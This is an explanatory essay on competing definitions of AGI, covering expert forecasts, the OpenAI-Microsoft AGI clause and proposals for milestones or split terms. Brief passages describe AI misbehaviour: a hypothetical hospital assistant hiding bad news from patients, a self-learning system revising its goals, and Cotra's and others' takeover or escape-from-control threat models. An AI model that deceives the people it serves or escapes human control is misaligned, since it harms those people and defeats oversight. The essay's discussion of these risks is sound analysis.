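The question about full automation also had people think about several particular jobs before giving a date, which may have reminded them of difficulties. Only the question about tasks told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions went to different participants, so nobody had to give consistent answers to both.

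*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the 69-year gap in AI Impacts' 2023 survey as a framing effect. This is probably right, but the review attributes to AI Impacts an older definition by Müller and Bostrom that covers only *most* professions. Under that definition, a much later date for *all* occupations would be unsurprising. The gap is puzzling only because both of AI Impacts' questions use the word "every".

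### Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute

The forecasting website Metaculus tries to avoid this kind of ambiguity by listing tests. Its question about a "weakly general" AI asks when a single system will be able to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used in the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on sentences in which it must work out what a pronoun refers to;
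- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

A separate question about the "first general" AI system has harder tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send images and sound and try to show that it is a machine. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average 90% on exam questions across dozens of subjects with none below 75%, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Forecasters have generally expected this system to arrive several years after the weakly general one.

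Both questions require some breadth and a certain level of performance, so they measure a mixture of generality and human-level ability. Chollet's objection applies to them, since developers know the tests in advance and can prepare for them. They are also weak tests of cognitive completeness. A system could pass all eight tests even if it forgot everything overnight. A system that could do any office job might fail because it couldn't assemble a model car.

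The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of experts, uses a demanding definition of AGI. Its median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The strict definition alone may not explain this late date, because high-level machine intelligence is a hardly less strict standard and its median forecast is eight years earlier. The two forecasts come from different people surveyed at different times, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the definitions.

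Even the numbers can mean different things, because the institute sometimes asks panelists to predict what other panelists will say. *Introducing LEAP*, a forum discussion of the panel, describes how the institute first reported the answers to one such question as ordinary probabilities, then corrected the wording after readers objected. In the corrected version it quotes, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI in 2030 most closely matches a "rapid" scenario. That differs from a 23% chance of rapid progress, since an expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect a quarter of the other panelists to disagree.

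### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

Changing the question's wording moved the median forecast in AI Impacts' latest survey by 56 years, and in the previous survey by 69. If one person says that AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2042 and another says 2098, it helps to check which question each is quoting before looking for a deeper disagreement.

But people also disagree widely when they answer the same question. AI Impacts says individuals in the 2023 survey "disagreed a lot" about both milestones. The combined forecast for full automation gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Those two dates use the same definition but are 79 years apart, which is more than the gap between the forecasts for the two questions.

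Merging the questions doesn't remove the uncertainty either. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. His forecast gives a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Some of that 55-year range comes from the difference between the questions he merged, but wording alone is unlikely to explain all of it.

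The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the survey defined AGI for all respondents as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was originally trained for. Under that definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it was impossible.

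The definition doesn't say how wide "a wide range" is, so two researchers who knew exactly what Astra could do might still give different answers. But 52.4% of the sample thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough. This disagreement is mostly about technology, and a better definition wouldn't remove it. The survey is small (22.3% is 23 people), so the exact percentages matter less than the spread of answers.

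No survey has varied the definition while holding everything else fixed across all these forecasts, so nobody can say exactly how much of the total spread comes from definitions. Trends are somewhat easier to interpret. AI Impacts asked almost the same questions in 2022 and 2023, yet the forecast date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Definitions can't explain that change, but the sample might explain a little of it, because AI Impacts drew respondents from two conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023. Researchers had also just seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, which may have changed their forecasts.

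### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A vague definition of AGI matters more in a contract than in a forecast, because it can be worth billions of dollars to one side. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to use its technology, but the licence excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, which its charter defines in terms of economically valuable work, and Microsoft would have rights only to technology from before that point. OpenAI presented this as a way to keep the most powerful systems under the control of its nonprofit and its mission.

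In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI. Under that definition, OpenAI would have AGI once it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

This threshold doesn't measure generality, human-level ability or cognitive completeness. A narrow program could in principle pass it by designing one extremely successful drug, while a system with every human faculty would fail if competitors forced OpenAI to sell it cheaply. The threshold is attractive because profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but this advantage is limited because the reported wording concerns profits a system is *capable* of generating, which someone would have to estimate.

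The clause also gave each company a reason to prefer a different meaning of "AGI". OpenAI would be free of its obligations once AGI arrived, so Microsoft could use the technology for longer if that happened late. In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure its business, and the clause became a main point of dispute. According to press reports, Microsoft wanted to keep its access after AGI, and OpenAI was reluctant to give up its right to end that access. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already dismissed the idea of a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself, and said he would look for much faster economic growth instead.

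On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a compromise. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would have to share revenue until the panel verified AGI.

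The panel would have dealt with the conflict of interest, but its members would still have needed a definition, and the announcement didn't include one. As members, Chen and Marcus could have looked at the same test results and voted differently, because one would excuse a model's invented facts and the other would not. The outcome might have depended on who chose the members.

The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't use the term "AGI", and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* states that the clause is gone.

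So the companies replaced a disputed concept with two dates and a sum of money. Brockman's remark in September that he personally thought AGI had arrived did not affect how long OpenAI must pay Microsoft. A year earlier, a formal declaration could have ended those obligations, and outsiders would have had good reason to suspect the motive. OpenAI may still benefit from such claims in other ways, such as by attracting customers and investors.

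### Dangerous abilities without AGI

People who plan for AI risks can't replace the concept of AGI with a date, because the danger depends on what systems can do. They also can't safely wait for everyone to agree that AGI has arrived before taking precautions, for the same reasons that made the contract hard to apply.

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, argues that "When will we have AGI?" is the wrong question to focus on. He would rather ask which capabilities future systems will have, which tasks those capabilities will make possible, and what people or systems could then do. He found the arguments that AGI is close unconvincing, and expected near-future AI systems to keep roughly the uneven capabilities of language models. But he thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that the near-term risk is small, because such a system could become very powerful in some domains while remaining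 far below human level in others.

Suppose a model can find security flaws in software faster than any human team, but forgets everything between sessions and can't plan more than a few hours ahead. It isn't cognitively complete and may not count as AGI under any demanding definition. A criminal group could still use it to break into a hospital's computers, because the members can keep track of the work and plan further ahead themselves. Sotala's concern depends on human-level or superhuman ability in particular domains, not on generality or a full set of faculties.

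Someone who replied to Sotala thought that an AI's particular abilities matter less than whether, together, they let it handle about as broad a range of problems as a human can. Sotala agreed that such an AI would definitely threaten humanity's survival, but argued that an AI could also be a serious danger without that breadth.

His argument is strongest when people can supply whatever the system lacks. A missing memory would be a much greater handicap for an AI that tried to pursue its own plan for months against human opposition. Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison with an engine fits this case better than it fit mathematics. Even so, a planner would need to know whether written notes or other tools could make up for the missing memory, and she couldn't learn that from the label "not yet AGI".

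The same point applies to forecasts. A commenter on AI Impacts' summary of its 2023 survey argued that AI could kill everyone before we ever saw high-level machine intelligence or full automation of labour, so progress towards those milestones is weak evidence of how close we are to catastrophe. That may be too strong, since a system that is better at everything is also better at dangerous things. But something very bad could certainly happen before 2042.

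Some of the most alarmed recent warnings don't depend on AGI either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several from the autumn of 2026. One is from Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who expects an "intelligence explosion" next year. The fear is that AI will speed up AI research, producing better AI that speeds up the research further. This would require great ability at AI research, which is a small part of what people can do. A system might have that ability and still be unable to make coffee or recognize a caller's voice.

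The most influential new evidence for this feedback loop is a report from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. However, Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most worried, agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Mother Jones reports that most people in this community expect extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months. If they are right about the mechanism, the thing to monitor is AI's contribution to research, which a test of general intelligence might not reveal.

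### Systems that keep learning

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), worries about a different confusion, between two kinds of AI that are both called "AGI". He accepts the term for today's language models, which are fairly general and near human level. But people also use it for an AI that could think about any topic, including topics outside its training, which he thinks would be much harder to align.

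He compares current language models to an intelligent person who has lost the parts of the brain that store memories of events and has severe damage to the frontal lobes, which help people pursue goals flexibly. A fully general AI would be able to remember events and pursue goals flexibly. To understand new topics, it would have to direct its own learning, so its knowledge and beliefs would keep changing after its developers had finished testing it.

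Suppose a hospital tests an AI assistant thoroughly and finds that it always acts in patients' interests. If the model is frozen, the results are good evidence of how it will behave next year. But if it learns from every patient, it may come to believe that anxious people recover more slowly, and start hiding bad news from them. Its goal hasn't changed, but the hospital tested it before it had this belief. Herd adds that a system able to think about its own goals might revise them, so developers would need to align it in a way that lasts through such thinking. They would also need to account for its awareness of its situation and its possible attempts to improve itself.

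Herd's concern depends mainly on lasting learning, one of the faculties on the list for cognitive completeness, and on the generality to take on unfamiliar problems. It depends much less on human-level ability. A frozen model that outperformed every professional wouldn't raise the problem of changing beliefs in this form, but a mediocre system that never stopped learning would, although its mistakes would probably do less harm.

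Sotala and Herd could both be right about the risks, but they disagree about what will come next. Herd expects developers to build fully general AI very soon after the limited kind, because the missing abilities are useful and, he thinks, easy to add. Sotala expected the uneven profile to last for a while. Hassabis still listed continuous learning among the missing pieces in January 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, which suggests at least this ability is harder to add than Herd thought.

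Herd also suggests that the ambiguity helps explain why some people put the existential risk from AGI below 1% and others above 99%. People who aren't worried tend to imagine a tool, which can be as dangerous as a nuclear weapon but does harm only if someone decides to use it or makes a mistake. People who are worried tend to imagine something more like a tiger that wants to eat you and can work out how to get past your defences. This probably explains some of the disagreement, but two people who both imagine the second kind of AGI can still disagree about whether anyone will build it and whether its developers could control it.

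The distinction between frozen and learning systems is already unclear in practice. A customer-service AI that keeps notes can pick up a bad lesson one day and act on it the next, even though its weights never change. But its operators can read the notes and delete the lesson, which is much harder to do with a belief spread across billions of weights.

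## Should the word be split, replaced or kept?

Some people apply "AGI" to a chatbot whose training has ended, while others reserve it for a machine that keeps learning, so when a government promises to prepare for AGI, it is unclear which it means. People could split the term into several, replace it with concrete milestones, give AI researchers a different goal, or keep the word and define it more strictly.

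### Splitting the term

The most direct change would be to report generality, human-level ability and cognitive completeness separately. Evaluators might then report that GPT-5 could attempt a very wide range of written tasks, did acceptable work on 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and scored zero on tests of storing new memories. Someone deciding whether to use the model, or whether to worry about it, would learn more from those three facts than from a yes or no on whether it is AGI.

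Finer terms become more necessary as AI improves. One forum commenter points out that the direction of your house is clear from two miles away but meaningless when you are standing in the hallway. Likewise, "human-level" made sense as a direction when AI was far below it, but as AI gets closer, it helps to discuss working memory, planning and creativity separately.

A simpler option is to split AGI by level of ability alone. One writer on AI governance proposes four phases: below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent AGI. Early chatbots such as ChatGPT belong to the first phase, because they could do many kinds of task but were worse than people on average. Each phase brings its own risks. Below-human systems can spread bias and false information, human-level ones can take jobs and concentrate wealth, and moderately superhuman ones may escape control. The writer hopes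 that decision-makers will prepare for each phase and stop arguing about which one is the real AGI.

"Below-human AGI" is a useful label because it lets us call a system general without implying that it is good at anything. A participant in the online discussion *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* suggests the similar term "baby AGI" for a system that can solve new problems about as well as some people can, even if it is below average.

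However, the first three phases depend on how well a system performs tasks, while the last begins when humanity would have no chance in a fight against it. The outcome of such a fight would also depend on how many copies of the system are running, what they can control and whether anyone can switch them off. The writer also defines AGI at the start as AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide range of tasks, which would exclude everything in the first phase.

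Splitting AGI into three properties avoids this mixture, but each property still needs a threshold. We would have to decide how many kinds of problem are enough for generality, which humans to compare a system with, and how weak a memory can be before we call it missing. Even human ability is hard to define without stating the conditions. Another commenter asks when humans first became able to design a rocket to the moon. The usual answer is the 1960s, but one could also say the Stone Age, if people then lacked only the right surroundings, or never, since nobody alone in a room with a notepad could do it.

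Some of what people want from AGI also doesn't fit well into the three properties. Autonomy isn't part of any of them, and learning is part of two, since it is one of the faculties needed for completeness and also helps make a system general. Economic effect fits even less well. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a machine can displace a worker because it is cheap and easy to copy, without matching the worker's mind, and that it can match people at things nobody gets paid to do.

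We could add more terms for the different properties associated with AGI. One suggestion is "real AGI", where "real" stands for reasoning, reflective entities with autonomy and learning. But even with five or six terms, people would probably want a single word for a system that had all the properties, and they already have "AGI".

### Replacing it with milestones

Toner would rather give up the word. She thinks people mostly use it for two purposes, and that there are better ways to serve both. The first is to predict that the world will change abruptly once a certain kind of AI exists. She would instead name that kind of AI and explain why it would matter.

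| Milestone | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| AI that does AI research without people | An intelligence explosion |
| AI as adaptable as humans | Massive job losses that never reverse |
| AI that doesn't need humans for energy, chips or anything else | AI could dispense with us |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | We should treat AI very differently |

These could arrive years apart and in almost any order, so someone who predicts one of them should not get credit when another arrives.

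The second purpose is to say that AI still has a lot of room to improve. Toner suggests saying that directly, or using "superintelligence", which is also vague but far enough beyond today's systems to indicate a direction. "Superintelligence" may not work for long. One reader replied that misleading definitions of it were already appearing, and a commenter elsewhere thought that existing methods could soon reach it in areas where computers can check the answers.

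In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a concrete milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. This means a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and power supply, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

At first the AIs would have to maintain power stations and data centres, presumably using robots. To make and house more chips, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers and construct buildings. Eventually they would need new materials and sources of energy, and protection against hazards such as geomagnetic storms. The milestone therefore requires a very wide range of abilities, but people can use it without first agreeing on a list of them.

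Cotra chose self-sufficiency as her milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before they could look after themselves would soon stop working too, so growing self-sufficiency is a warning sign. She adds that AI might take control while still depending on people for physical work, and that nobody should wait for full self-sufficiency before taking precautions. Her milestone also reveals disagreements that the term "AGI" can hide. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She bets that many people who say we already have AGI would find that forecast crazy.

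Whether AI reaches this milestone depends on how people deploy it. If humans still ran the power stations when they died, AI that was capable of running every station might be unable to build enough robots in time. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects companies in the AI industry to automate their work within a couple of years of being able to, so anyone who expects a long delay has a real disagreement with her about the future. But she also expects an ambiguous period in which a few people still work here and there in the supply chain and nobody is sure whether the AIs could replace them, which would be hard to test by removing the people.

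AI Futures (2025), the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses some milestones that would come earlier. An *Automated Coder* is an AI that could replace all the programmers on a project to build AGI. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* could also replace the researchers, which would require what the group calls research taste, including the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results. To predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, the group extends the trend in METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, and guesses what length would be enough. It then adjusts for factors such as limits on computing power and AI's help with the research.

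A company could check fairly directly whether it had reached the first milestone, fully automated coding, by seeing whether it still needed programmers. Predicting when that will happen is harder. Between April and December 2025, the group's median forecast moved three to five years later, mostly because the group had improved its forecasting model and very little because of how it defined the milestone.

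The group's later milestones have the same problems as "AGI". One requires AI to match top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks", and Cotra complains that phrases like this make people's eyes glaze over and mean different things to different readers. Another, superintelligence, requires AI to lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, but most tasks have no scale for measuring that. AI Futures also acknowledges that its model's step from research ability to general ability is very rough.

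Milestones like Cotra's are also more informative about the effects of AI than about what the AI is like. Bacteria maintain and copy themselves without our help but are not generally intelligent. Cotra's AI population would need science and engineering, but it might consist of thousands of specialized systems, none of which could do another's job. A school choosing an AI tutor would learn little from knowing that such a population existed. Cotra thinks different purposes call for different milestones, so she would probably accept this limitation, but the school would still need words for what its tutor can do.

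### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that humans are general, want to change the goal of AI research as well as its name. They propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI), which is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills.

They require a definition to set a goal that is possible in theory, to be consistent, and to provide a clear way to measure progress. They think most well-known definitions of AGI fail at least one of these requirements. Legg and Hutter's fails the first, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. Hendrycks and colleagues' fails the second, because it treats human abilities as general. OpenAI's fails the third, because testing it would require an ever-growing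 list of jobs.

SAI has an advantage as a research goal because it doesn't require anyone to build one system that is good at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues think the AI that predicts protein structures should be separate from the one that folds laundry. AlphaFold, for example, made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that one problem. Training a model on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but it can make the model worse when they compete for the same capacity. SAI also makes learning central, whereas the three-way split divides learning between generality and completeness.

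SAI is probably no clearer than AGI. "Any task humans can do" is an even longer list than OpenAI's, so it is just as hard to test. Goldfeder and colleagues would answer that they measure the speed of learning rather than each skill, but testers still have to choose which skills to teach. They also have to choose a unit for measuring speed. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in an hour from a million examples, and another takes a week but needs only fifty. The first takes less time, but the second learns more from each example. Chollet's definition accounts for this difference. Goldfeder and colleagues mention efficiency and limited resources, but their stated measure is only speed.

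That measure also doesn't match the definition very well. A system could learn quickly but stop improving at the level of a mediocre human, so it would score well for speed without being superhuman. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined because they think the choice between, for instance, economic value and what society agrees on makes little difference to their argument. But the choice affects which systems qualify. Understanding whale song might count as useful if the standard is what people care about, but not if it is what they will pay for.

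They also think SAI favours systems with an internal model of how the world works, an approach LeCun was already recommending in 2022. He may well be right, but it would be wise to remember his preference when judging a goal he helped define.

### A common standard for definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a way to judge definitions of AGI without adding another. The method rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria:

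- **Testability:** whether competent people could agree that a system had met the definition.
- **Generality:** whether the definition requires breadth across areas fixed in advance, or success on tasks for which nobody prepared the system.
- **Autonomy:** whether it states if the system must act on its own. Either answer earns a high rating, but silence earns a low one.
- **Standard of comparison:** whether it specifies which humans, or what other standard, the system has to match.
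- **Stability:** whether the same rule would give comparable results over time.

Instead of a total score, Aguilera Briones adds questions about power: who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who decides whether a system has passed, who can check or appeal that decision, and who can change the rule.

Definitions fall into five families, according to what they count as an achievement:

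| What counts | Example | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at tasks | A composite of common claims | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing workers | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a scale | Morris and colleagues | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human mental abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
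| Efficient learning | Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position rejects any single definition. It rates low for testability, and the other criteria don't apply.

The criteria can be applied to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI in terms of work. Testers could in principle check whether a system outperforms humans at their jobs, but they would have to decide whether it must replace workers or only be able to. "Most economically valuable work" requires breadth, but someone still has to choose the occupations. The charter requires systems to be "highly autonomous" but gives no condition that anyone could check. It refers to "humans" without specifying which workers to compare the system with or at what cost. It also has no procedure for updating the list of occupations as the economy changes.

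OpenAI wrote the definition of AGI in its charter and could benefit financially from either claiming or denying that it has achieved AGI. The charter names nobody to judge whether a system qualifies, and it gives outsiders no way to check or appeal the decision.

Several of these gaps would be easy to fill. OpenAI could publish a list of occupations, require a system to outperform the median worker in each at no greater cost, and date any later changes. People might still think this a poor definition of intelligence, but they could agree much more easily on whether a system met it.

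Aguilera Briones also tests the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On the evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the first family of definitions could support it. Hendrycks and colleagues also refer to a well-educated adult, but they require AI to match that adult in every domain, and the models they tested had no lasting memory. Chollet's definition didn't support the claim either, because the best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition solved only 24% of a private set of puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make the puzzle evidence out of date, but they don't affect the point about memory.

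Aguilera Briones chose and rated the definitions alone, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same ratings. The "high" rating for Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of comparison looks generous, because "a well-educated adult" understates what their tests demand.

A bad definition could also get perfect ratings. Suppose someone defined AGI as correctly answering at least 80% of 500 published exam questions, across ten subjects fixed in advance, with prompting allowed and every revision numbered and dated. That definition would arguably rate high on all five criteria, but a program could meet it by looking up stored answers. The criteria measure how well a definition can settle public disputes, which Aguilera Briones distinguishes from how well it describes intelligence.

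Other purposes might need different criteria. People who only want to coordinate their work can tolerate some vagueness, and a definition that triggers safety precautions should probably allow some false alarms. A standard for definitions doesn't help when no definition is given, as in Jensen Huang's announcements.

### Keeping a vague word

People could also keep "AGI" without any formal standard. Toner accepts that "love", "justice" and "freedom" are vague but still useful, because listeners understand roughly what the speaker has in mind. She thinks this is no longer true of "AGI", but others disagree. One forum commenter sees a large difference between companies trying to build AGI and those making more ordinary products, such as image generators. The commenter argues that companies exaggerate with the term because the distinction matters, and that abandoning the term would be a poor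 response. People who use the word can also still discuss specific abilities.

Doctors use "health" in this way. They don't need an exact definition to know what medicine is for, and they can measure a patient's blood pressure or kidney function separately. But a hospital would be foolish to sign a contract that paid it only once a patient was "healthy", unless the contract defined the word. "AGI" can likewise be clear enough to describe a company's ambitions but too vague to decide who owes whom money, and OpenAI and Microsoft ran into this kind of trouble.

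### Is the choice of definition a value judgement?

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, also compare intelligence with health. Both are what philosophers call *thick concepts*, which describe and evaluate at the same time. When we call someone healthy, we describe her body and imply that it is in a good state, and when we call behaviour intelligent, we similarly imply that it is good in some way. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having, and that this is a political and ethical question as well as a technical one.

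They find such judgements even in definitions that look neutral. Morris and colleagues wanted to give researchers a common language for measuring progress, but their scale leaves out physical tasks. It therefore counts a lawyer's skill at drafting a contract but not a nurse's skill at lifting a patient. They also want tests to include things that people value for reasons other than money, even when these are harder to measure. Others might reasonably choose differently, and no experiment could show who was right.

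Other judgements are easy to miss because so many researchers share them. Most tests examine one system working alone, although people usually solve difficult problems together. Nick Bostrom thinks the comparison should include humanity's combined abilities. Many definitions also treat intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. By that standard, a machine that filled the world with paperclips could be extremely intelligent. If intelligence included judging which goals were worth pursuing, developers might try to build machines that could object to their instructions.

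Splitting "AGI" into three properties would still require these judgements. Someone would have to set the thresholds and decide, for example, whether a judge blind from birth lacks something essential. Choosing these three properties, and leaving out consciousness or kindness, is also a judgement about what matters.

But splitting the term makes the judgements easier to see. Two people can think they disagree about what a model can do when they actually disagree about whether memory matters. Once they agree to test whether the model remembers a name after two days, their values shouldn't affect the result.

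Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that this kind of openness is enough. Research they cite on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found that explaining the value judgements behind emissions figures doesn't help most people, because they would need to understand carbon accounting to propose an alternative. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people whom AI will affect to have a say in defining its goals. They mention elected representatives and citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of ordinary people debates an issue. They don't propose a referendum on every detail.

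Aguilera Briones has a similar concern about whole countries. Nineteen Latin American countries produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output but receive about 1.12% of its AI investment, and they mostly use definitions that people elsewhere have written. They can't write every standard, but Aguilera Briones thinks they should at least be able to challenge the ones they adopt and refuse later changes.

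The comparison with climate reports is only partly right. People don't need technical training to have an opinion on whether a machine that forgets everyone overnight should count as having a complete mind. But they do need some training to notice that a test awards nearly a third of its vision points for generating pictures and videos, or that a human baseline leaves out everyone who failed. Splitting the term would make it easier for the public to take part in the larger choices, but test designers would still make many of the smaller ones.
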